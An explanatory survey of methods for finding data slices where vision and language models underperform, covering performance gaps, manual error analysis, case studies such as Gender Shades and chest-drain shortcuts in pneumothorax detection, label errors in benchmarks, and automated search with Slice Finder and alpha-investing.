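# Finding model failures by inspecting data and slicing test sets in language and vision

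## What a data slice is and why an average score can hide failures

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its accuracy, the share of test examples with known answers that it gets right. A model can have high accuracy on the whole test set and still fail on a recognisable part of its inputs, such as photographs taken in snow or sums with large numbers. Researchers call such a part a slice. They have developed many ways of finding the slices on which a model does badly, from reading its mistakes one at a time to using algorithms that sort thousands of examples. Rare errors are the hardest test of these methods, because a developer is unlikely to come across them by chance before the model goes into use.

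### Slices, gaps and hypotheses

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a characteristic that a person can name. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of vintage cars in a large collection of photographs, and lists subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. A slice is called an error slice only if the model does markedly worse on it than on the rest of the data.

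"Markedly" needs a number. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all the data − accuracy on the slice

They count the model as underperforming when the gap exceeds a threshold the investigator chooses. With a threshold of 0.2, the model must fall short by more than 20 percentage points. Each of their experiments used data from a single class, such as every picture containing a stop sign, so the first term was the accuracy on that class.

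Other papers make slightly different comparisons. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the slice with the examples outside it. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), traditional methods compare average error in the slice with average error overall. *GH-ESD* itself replaces yes-or-no membership with a score for how strongly each example fits a description, and looks for descriptions where error rises consistently with the score. For a small slice with fixed membership, comparing with all the data or only with the rest makes little difference. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, the gap against the whole equals (1 − p) times the gap against the rest, so the two gaps are nearly equal at 2% of the data and differ by a factor of two at 50%.

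A useful group needs both a low score and coherence, the degree to which its members fit one human description. Without coherence, anyone could gather all of a model's mistakes into a group with zero accuracy and learn nothing from it. From a coherent group, a person can form a failure hypothesis, a statement in words of where the model underperforms, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow". Because this statement also covers images outside the group, someone else can test it on new photographs of stop signs in snow.

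### How the average hides the slice

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 test images, of which 200 belong to one slice.

| | Images | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 96% | 9,408 |
| All images | 10,000 | 95.28% | 9,528 |

The performance gap is 35.28 points, yet the overall score looks good. Raising accuracy on the slice to 96%, the same as on the other images, would increase the average by only 0.72 points. If accuracy on the slice instead fell from 60% to 30%, a gain of about 0.6 points on the other images would cancel the loss, and the new version would have the same overall score as the old one despite a far more serious defect.

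*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns the use of language models in place of human survey respondents, describes accuracy over a full sample as a weighted average that the largest groups dominate. It recommends reporting the worst group's performance beside the average. This is sensible, but it requires someone to have defined the groups already, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that the relevant ones are often hard to know in advance. This difficulty has led to interest in slice discovery methods, algorithms that take a model and labelled data and return candidate error slices without anyone specifying what to look for.

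Current language models show the same pattern. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided several benchmarks into fine-grained groups by the skill each question requires. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on questions involving computation with large numbers. That gap warrants some caution because it was the widest among many groups, and a difference of seven answers in a group of 17 would be enough to produce it.

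An average score does not always mislead. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that in biology, Qwen3 language models with higher overall accuracy were also better in every subfield. The pattern did not hold in physics. The smallest model scored 24.5% overall but 56.5% on quantum mechanics, where a larger Qwen3 model scored 34.8%.

Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of task when scores are very high. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models tested. That share does not by itself show that models did worse on visual questions, because it also depends on how many questions were visual, and the team built the test from questions that at least one model had already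 got wrong.

### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases of error slices and sorted them by cause: rare subclasses, correlations that the model exploits, and noisy labels.

Averaging also puts rare subclasses at a disadvantage during training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples, so a subclass that makes up 1% of them contributes little to that average, and the model can score well without learning it. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe this effect for facts in text. The expected correction to the model from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and updates from more common material frequently overwrite the few corrections that a rare fact produces.

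A language example is named-entity disambiguation, the task of deciding whether "Lincoln" in a sentence means the president, the city or the car. Several studies have found that systems for this task do worse on entities that rarely appear in their training data. In vision, de Vries and colleagues found in 2019 that publicly available object-recognition systems often failed on household items that are common in non-Western countries and low-income communities but rare in the photographs developers had collected.

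Models can make errors when an incidental cue is correlated with the right answer in the training data. Dermatologists mark suspicious moles with violet surgical ink, so ink and melanoma tend to appear together in skin photographs. Winkler and colleagues showed in 2019 that melanoma detectors often rely on the ink. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the resulting error slice as the cases where the cue and the right answer disagree. Here, these are melanomas without ink, which such a model tends to miss, and harmless moles with ink, which it tends to flag. Models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it have the same defect.

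In language, the cue can be sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the open OLMo-2 models on factual statements in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the statements correctly when fact and pattern matched as in training, but 40% when the facts appeared in a pattern from a different subject area. One model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", though this is an extreme case because such scrambled prompts produced the expected answer at most 28% of the time.

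Shaib and colleagues built the correlation into the data themselves, so their experiment shows that models can pick up such a pattern, but not how often they do. However, they also found signs of it without any extra training. OLMo-2-7B's score on classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when they swapped in unfamiliar patterns.

Noisy labels are harmful when the errors are concentrated in one slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of annotators from one country labelling street signs in another. They also cite Fries and colleagues, who in 2019 trained a classifier of heart-valve malformations on scans labelled by short programs rather than doctors. Such programs can systematically mislabel a whole slice, and a model trained on those labels may then fail on it.

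A low score on a slice can come from errors in the test itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam was faulty, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions, most often a wrong answer in the key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the virology questions as published and 91% when only the error-free questions were counted. Retraining the model because of the lower score would have addressed the wrong problem. Reading the examples and labels in a suspicious group before blaming the model helps avoid this mistake.

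### Confusion matrices, embeddings and clusters

Finding a group to be suspicious of takes some machinery, and three pieces of it recur throughout the field. The simplest is the confusion matrix, a table that sorts a classifier's answers by what it predicted and what was true. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter:

| | Actually spam | Actually not spam |
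|---|---|---|
| Filter predicts spam | True positive: spam goes to the spam folder | False positive: a legitimate email goes to the spam folder |
| Filter predicts not spam | False negative: spam reaches the inbox | True negative: a legitimate email reaches the inbox |

False negatives and false positives are worth examining separately because they often have different explanations. The melanoma detector's false negatives include cancers without ink, and its false positives include harmless moles with ink. But a confusion matrix groups all errors of one kind together, so it can show that a filter misses spam but not that most of the missed spam is in Portuguese.

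Forming finer groups requires a measure of how similar examples are, which an embedding provides. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Google's *Embeddings* uses food as an example, with one number for how much a dish resembles a sandwich and another for how much it resembles a dessert. A hot dog might be at (0.2, −0.5) and an apple strudel at (0.5, 0.3), a distance of about 0.85, while a shawarma would be much closer to the hot dog.

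Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which a model learns during training and which rarely have meanings as clear as "dessertness". Embeddings also depend on the training task. Cereal and breakfast sausage are close together in an embedding trained to suggest dishes by time of day, but far apart in one trained to pick out vegetarian food. This limits slice finding because, if an embedding does not encode snow, the snowy photographs will be scattered throughout it.

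Google's *What is clustering?* defines clustering as the automatic grouping of similar data points that carry no group labels. One common algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. An investigator can then measure the model's accuracy in each cluster and look first at the worst. The clusters have no names, so a person or another model still has to decide what the examples in each one have in common.

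### From a suspicious group to a decision

The methods differ mostly in how they find the group, and the rest of the process is much the same across them. Johnson and colleagues describe an example of this process for a self-driving car's object detector.

1. Collect the model's predictions on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. Here these are dashboard photographs from field tests.
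2. Find a suspicious group, by reading errors, splitting the data by a recorded attribute such as weather, or clustering.
3. State a failure hypothesis: the model fails to identify stop signs in snowy surroundings.
4. Test the hypothesis on fresh examples that match the description and played no part in suggesting it.
5. Act on the result. The company might gather more training pictures in snowy regions, or delay the release there.

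Skipping the fourth step can lead the company to fix a problem that doesn't exist. If the 10,000 images of the earlier example are divided at random into 500 groups of 20, six or seven groups will have an accuracy of 80% or less by chance alone. A search for the worst groups will find these, and people are good at seeing a theme in 20 pictures. Johnson and colleagues warn that if the model in fact handles snow well, the company wastes its effort and may make the model worse on other groups. Chen and colleagues guard against this by building their groups on one half of the questions and rechecking the weak groups on the other half.

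The first step uses held-out data to test whether the model works on examples it did not train on. Google's *Datasets* advises this for any model, as stronger proof that it works. The reason is especially clear for slices, since a model may have memorised the handful of snowy stop signs in its training set. It would then score perfectly on those signs and fail on new ones. Noisy labels add to the problem, because a model that has learned to reproduce wrong labels looks correct when its answers are scored against those same labels.

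A developer who knows about an error slice before deployment can still choose where to use the model, or whether to use it at all. For example, Stanford AI Lab describes a diagnostic model that underperforms on younger patients and so should probably not be used in a children's hospital. After release, the model's mistakes harm patients, and the correct diagnosis that would expose a mistake may come late or never. Which slices are worth the effort depends on how the model will be used. When the same group examined a standard image classifier, its weak spots appeared to include racing cars and car interiors. A maker of self-driving cars might not care about errors on interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would care about errors on racing cars.

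## Case reports: failures found by reading errors and splitting test sets by hand

The simplest way to find an error slice is to read a model's mistakes and look for something they have in common. Someone who already suspects that the model does poorly on a particular group of examples can instead mark which test examples belong to that group and compare the scores. Neither approach needs special software, and people found several of the best-known failures of vision and language models in one of these two ways.

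Most of the evidence for inspecting errors and splitting test sets by hand consists of case reports, which are published accounts of a failure that somebody found. A good case report proves that the failure exists but gives little idea of how often inspection succeeds, because people seldom publish inspections that found nothing and cannot count the failing slices they overlooked.

### Reading errors step by step

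No standard procedure exists, but a careful manual error analysis usually goes roughly as follows.

1. Run the model on held-out data and draw a random sample of its errors, perhaps 100 out of 1,000.
2. Look at each error with the input, the model's answer and the recorded answer side by side.
3. Write a short note on what seems to have gone wrong, without deciding on categories yet.
4. Group the notes into categories and write a definition of each.
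5. Count the errors in each category.
6. Ask a second reader to sort the same errors using only the definitions, and compare the results.

The categories often need several drafts. When Kelly and colleagues planned *Humanity's First Exam*, they collected social-media posts of elementary mistakes by language models and sorted them into five broad areas, such as arithmetic and visual perception. In a trial with 500 questions, they found that one question often required several skills, so they settled on 23 narrower abilities.

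Counts from a sample give only rough estimates. If 18 of 100 sampled errors belong to a category, its share of all errors could plausibly be from 12% to 27%. A slice responsible for 1% of all errors will be missing from more than a third of samples of 100.

A large count also does not establish an error slice, since the category may simply be common in the data. The two are related by:

error rate on the slice = overall error rate × (slice's share of the errors ÷ slice's share of the data)

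Suppose a detector is wrong on 5% of photographs, and 30% of its errors are on photographs taken at night. If night photographs also make up 30% of the test set, the error rate at night is 5%, the same as overall. If they make up 10%, it is 15%. Someone reading the errors therefore has to look at some of the correct answers too, to estimate how common night photographs are.

Two readers will sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If readers agree on 80% of the errors and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.6. A low value often means that the definitions are vague.

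Discussion among reviewers can also change whether a prediction counts as a mistake. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) formed a panel of five to review a model's mistakes on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The panel discussed every image on which its members disagreed, then voted. Sometimes one member had spotted evidence that the other four had missed. In one case, the model had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and concluded that the model was right.

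### Choosing what to read first

A random sample is right for estimating how common each kind of error is. Finding the worst errors that way is slow, so investigators often rank the errors and read from the top.

One way to rank errors is by the probability the model gave to its wrong answer, highest first. Another is by the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The two rankings are identical when there are only two classes, but they can differ when there are a thousand, because a model may give the correct answer almost no probability while spreading the rest thinly over many others.

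*More slices, less truth* is a study of heart MRI, where "slices" are cross-sectional images of the body. It took the images with the highest loss and applied a technique that highlights the regions contributing most to a prediction. The highlighted regions were always structures around the heart, never the heart itself. This is good reason to distrust the model, but it explains the errors only if the model relied less on those structures in images it classified correctly.

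Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, rank examples by how the model's answers change during training. After each epoch, one pass through the training data, they record the probability p that the model gives to an example's recorded label. Over E epochs they calculate:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p

variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p − μ)²]

If a model gives an example's assigned label probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 over four epochs, the example has a confidence (mean) of 0.5 and a variability (standard deviation) of about 0.35. Plotting every example by these two numbers produces a dataset map. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with high variability are ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

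A dataset map takes little extra compute to produce during training, but outsiders cannot make one for a commercial model because they did not run its training. The map covers only training examples, so if a cluster of hard examples suggests a failure, that hypothesis still needs checking on held-out data.

### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain to let out the trapped air, so an X-ray that shows a drain usually belongs to a patient who has already been diagnosed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) made this their main example of hidden stratification, which occurs when a model performs differently on meaningful subclasses that the labels do not record. They tested schema completion, error auditing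 and algorithmic measurement as ways of detecting it.

In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subclasses matter and label the test data accordingly. The team tried it on two models, one that detects hip fractures and one that classifies X-rays of limbs and joints from the MURA collection as normal or abnormal. The results below also cover collapsed lungs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the model detects. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing yields 0.5.

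| Task | Measure | All cases | An easier subclass | A harder subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 1.000 (moderately displaced) | 0.900 (subtle) |
| Abnormal limb or joint | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (implanted metal) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with drain) | 0.77 (without drain) |

The hip model looks excellent overall because it missed only about 12 of 643 fractures. But about seven of those 12 were cervical fractures, which made up only 13% of all fractures. On MURA, poor labels probably contributed to the weak result for degenerative joint disease, since the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this slice clinically unimportant because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

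They also tried the approach on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. A model trained only on the broad labels did over 30 points worse on some subclasses than on their broad class as a whole. To check that this was not chance, they reassigned the subclass labels at random within each class, and the variance between subclasses fell by an average of 66%. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

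Schema completion can only test subclasses that somebody has thought of, whereas error auditing starts from the model's mistakes and can reveal others. A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives of a model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was visible, which made it possible to measure the difference in performance between the two groups.

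Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, and the model did much better on those cases. At a threshold that falsely flagged half of the negative scans, it caught 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without. The model therefore missed untreated patients more often, and their condition can be life-threatening.

Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. This comparison is less informative than the AUC because positive predictive value falls when a condition is rarer, even if the model is equally good at recognising it. If the team had compared both groups with the same negative scans, weighting the AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 by 80:20 would have given an overall AUC of about 0.91 instead of 0.87, so either the negative scans differed between the groups or the mix was not 80:20.

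The audit is strong evidence that this model had a dangerous defect, but much weaker evidence that auditing would find other defects. This one was easier to find because the radiologist knew what a drain meant and the slice contained a fifth of all the pneumothoraces. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that auditing can be relied on to find subsets that are rare but clinically important.

For algorithmic measurement, they used k-means to group the images in a class into two to five clusters, based on the model's internal representation of each image, and looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other had implanted metal. Even for collapsed lungs,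 the team checked the clusters against subclasses they had already identified. A radiologist who didn't know about those subclasses would still have had to notice that drains were missing from most of the high-error images.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, found that a later pneumothorax detector did not have this defect. It performed about as well in every subgroup they examined as on the whole test set.

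### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018) is probably the most influential example of splitting a test set by hand. In it, Buolamwini and Gebru examined commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a face as male or female. About 80% or more of the people in existing face benchmarks had lighter skin, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type.

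| System | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Splitting the test set by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, but 20.8% for women with darker skin.

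The photographs were official portraits, mostly well lit and with the subject facing the camera, so careless photography does not explain the gaps. The researchers did not have access to the companies' training data and could not establish the cause. They also could not find failures on characteristics they had not labelled.

All three companies soon responded by releasing new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on these in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not examined, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicity caused much of the improvement, although the comparison covers only a few companies, which differ in other ways. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender feature.

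### When the label is wrong

Buolamwini and Gebru could be fairly sure of their labels because their subjects were members of parliament, who are public figures. But in most test sets, some apparent mistakes are correct answers scored against wrong labels, as Gema and colleagues found in MMLU's virology questions.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They first got predictions for each example from a model that had not trained on it. They used these predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then selected that many suspects with the lowest margins. The margin is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label, so a strongly negative margin means the model gave another label a much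 higher probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each suspect, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

By this standard, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. In the ImageNet validation set, the workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 suspect labels, and those 2,916 make up about 6% of the whole set. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

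Across the ten datasets, 51% of the suspect labels proved to be wrong. In the other cases, the model was confidently mistaken about an example with an acceptable label. Anyone who reads confident errors first should expect a similar mix.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. On the mislabelled examples alone, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%. A developer whose data is noisier than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on uncorrected labels.

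The panel that identified the taxi also read every mistake a single model made. Vasudevan and colleagues used a part of ImageNet with about 20,000 images, for which earlier reviewers had recorded all the acceptable labels they could find. Their model, ViT-3B, appeared to make 676 mistakes. In 221 cases, no earlier reviewer had assessed the model's answer, and the panel decided that 140 of these answers were correct or that the recorded label was wrong. The panel then reread the remaining cases and found 378 genuine mistakes. The other 298 of the original 676, or 44%, were correct, unclear or the fault of the label, and the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

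The panel did not review images on which the model agreed with a wrong label, so its corrections could remove false mistakes from the count but not add real ones. The high rate of false mistakes does not seem limited to this model or test set. The panel also rejected 47 of 100 apparent mistakes on a newer version of ImageNet, and 92 of 198 new answers from a second model.

In 64% of the genuine mistakes, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object had no ImageNet class but resembled something that did, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. The panel attributed 14% to misleading surroundings and 8% to unusual examples of a class. It judged about 40% of the mistakes major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong.

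These categories are useful for deciding what to work on, but they are not slices, because knowing that the model "confused two similar things" doesn't help anyone predict which new photographs it will get wrong. The team looked for slices among the classes and found no consistent pattern. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, and the most common pair came up five times. The team concluded that adding data for a few classes would not fix many of the errors.

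Some individual mistakes suggested hypotheses about why the model failed. For example, the model called a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel. The team used embeddings to find the ten most similar training images, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation images was upright or outdoors. New photographs of hammers propped up in gardens would test whether the position and setting misled the model.

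Vasudevan and colleagues also compiled ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. A newer model, a fine-tuned version of CoCa, got 42 of them right. Any model not used to select the images would probably do somewhat better than the original four, because the images were chosen from those four models' mistakes.

### Shortcuts in language-inference data

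Inspecting the data can expose a weakness before anyone reads a model's errors. In natural-language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of these three cases.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers had left clues to the answer in the hypotheses they wrote. The task should be impossible without the premise, but a simple classifier trained only on the hypotheses scored 67% on SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. Workers had often added words such as "nobody" or "never" to write contradictions, and used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog", to write statements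 that the premise implied.

The researchers used this to split the test set, calling an example hard if the hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 72.7% on the hard part. Part of that drop probably has other causes, because examples that one classifier gets wrong may also be unusual or mislabelled.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested specific shortcuts. They suspected that models assume a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the same words. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples with such overlap supported the assumption and 261 contradicted it. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor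 paid the actor".

BERT, a leading language model of the period, scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. This result is more persuasive than a low score on naturally occurring hard examples because the HANS sentences are short and use common words. But artificial sentences cannot show how often the shortcut causes mistakes in ordinary text. Adding similar sentences to the training data greatly improved the scores, which suggests that the original data contained too few counterexamples.

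In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting values of its final layer and the order of the examples. The scores on MultiNLI were all between 83.6% and 84.8%, but the scores on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. Findings from inspecting one trained model may therefore not apply to the next version, even when the architecture, data and average score are the same.

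### Mistakes by current models

People still find failures this way in much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, groups its questions into 136 families of four closely related items. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The five best models were almost always right on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Each could solve all the families at least some of the time, so Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to unreliability rather than a missing ability.

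Arithmetic explains some of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time, if its errors are independent. The stricter score is still the relevant one for a user who needs the model to be right every time. In manual error analysis, a reader who sees one attempt per question will miss failures that occur only on the second or third.

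Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. The most common of these mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so if the models attempted every question equally often, their error rate was about twice as high on questions with images as on those without. Extra reasoning before answering helped far less with visual questions than with text.

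*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on a test made up entirely of visual tasks. It attributed only 53% to perception, 41% to failure to infer something the picture implied but didn't show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. The two breakdowns are compatible because the tests contain different questions and the categories have different boundaries. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so reading one model's errors can suggest useful hypotheses about another's.

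Neither breakdown measures how common such mistakes are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for their "shock value", meaning how absurd it is for a strong model to get them wrong, so they were unlikely to include dull failures. Google is now collecting more questions through a public competition that runs until 15 December 2026, but these will also be failures that somebody happened to notice.

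## Finding slices from recorded attributes and written rules

Test data often includes information about each example, such as the country and time of day of a photograph. A computer can use this information to search for error slices far more systematically than a person reading through the model's mistakes. It groups examples by short conditions, such as "country = X and time = night", and calculates how well the model does on each group. The conditions describe the group, so nobody has to work out what its examples have in common.

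Searching every slice is difficult because there are so many. Ten attributes with five possible values each give 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. Combinations of every length total 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, because each attribute can take one of its five values or be left out. Most of these slices contain no examples or too few to measure. A search therefore needs rules for which slices to examine, in what order, and when to stop.

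### How Slice Finder works

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool for data in tables. The paper's main example is a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

Slice Finder arranges possible slices in a lattice, a hierarchy in which each step down adds one condition. For example, "country = X and time = night" is one step below both "country = X" and "time = night". Slice Finder searches the lattice from the top down.

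1. Divide numerical attributes such as age into ranges. If an attribute has very many values, keep the most frequent and put the rest in an "other values" group.
2. Form every slice with one condition and calculate its effect size, φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²). L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the slice and on the rest of the data, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of those losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart.
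3. Queue the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold T, which the user chooses. Larger slices go first, and effect size breaks ties.
4. Apply Welch's t-test to each slice in the queue. It calculates t = (L₁ − L₂) ÷ √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, to judge whether chance could easily explain the difference.
5. Report the slices that pass. Add a further condition to those that failed either check, skip any new slice that lies inside a reported one, and return to step 2.
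6. Stop after finding the number of slices the user asked for, or when none are left.

Both checks are useful because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large slice, and a big difference can be due to chance in a very small one. The search tends to reach large slices with short descriptions first. These are easy to understand and affect average performance most, but the search may stop before it reaches rare failures.

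### An example with two attributes

Suppose a detector makes 80 errors on 1,000 street photographs, and the data records the country and time of day.

| | Day | Night | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 12 errors in 300 (4%) | 40 errors in 100 (40%) | 52 errors in 400 (13%) |
| Country Y | 20 errors in 500 (4%) | 8 errors in 100 (8%) | 28 errors in 600 (4.7%) |
| Both | 32 errors in 800 (4%) | 48 errors in 200 (24%) | 80 errors in 1,000 (8%) |

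If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, the effect size is 0.60 for "night", 0.30 for "country X" and 0.95 for "country X and night". It is zero for "country Y and night", where the error rate is the same as on the rest of the data.

With T at 0.4, Slice Finder reports "night" and never examines "country X and night", because the second slice lies inside the first. The developer might then collect night photographs from both countries, although the detector's error rate at night in country Y is no higher than its overall rate. With T at 0.7, "night" fails the first check, and the search continues to the narrower slice and finds it. Slice Finder has a slider for T, so a user can try both settings.

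### Alpha-investing

Slice Finder may run hundreds of significance tests, and each additional test makes it more likely to flag a harmless slice by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, but this number isn't known in advance because Slice Finder stops once it has found enough slices. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) adds the practical requirement that a tool should not report a difference and later withdraw it because the user ran more tests.

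Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, a method by Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing*, that treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test has a significance level a, the p-value below which it counts as a discovery. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule for updating the budget W:

- after a test that finds nothing, W falls by a ÷ (1 − a);
- after a discovery, W rises by a fixed reward.

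Suppose the budget and the reward are both 0.05. A cautious investigator tests the first slice at a = 0.01. If there is no discovery, the budget falls by 0.0101, leaving 0.0399 for later slices. A discovery raises the budget to 0.10, which allows more lenient tests afterwards.

Slice Finder uses a bolder policy, best-foot-forward, which risks the whole budget on each test. With a budget of 0.05, the first test's level is 0.0476, since 0.0476 ÷ 0.9524 = 0.05. A discovery raises the budget to 0.10 and the next level to 0.091, but under Foster and Stine's rule one failure would use up the budget and end the testing. The policy relies on the real error slices being first in the queue, so it suits large slices better than rare ones, which come last.

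Alpha-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. Foster and Stine describe this as a weaker guarantee than limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false, and *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that the two can be very different when results vary widely. If half of all searches return one false slice and the other half return 19 real ones, the marginal rate is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%, even though half the users receive only a false slice.

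### How well Slice Finder did

To test the search, Chung and colleagues created error slices by choosing conditions at random and flipping half the labels of the examples that met them. Slice Finder's lattice search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree or k-means clustering did. A decision tree divides the data into separate groups, so it cannot return overlapping slices. The test favoured the lattice search, however, because the created slices were combinations of recorded conditions, the kind it looks for.

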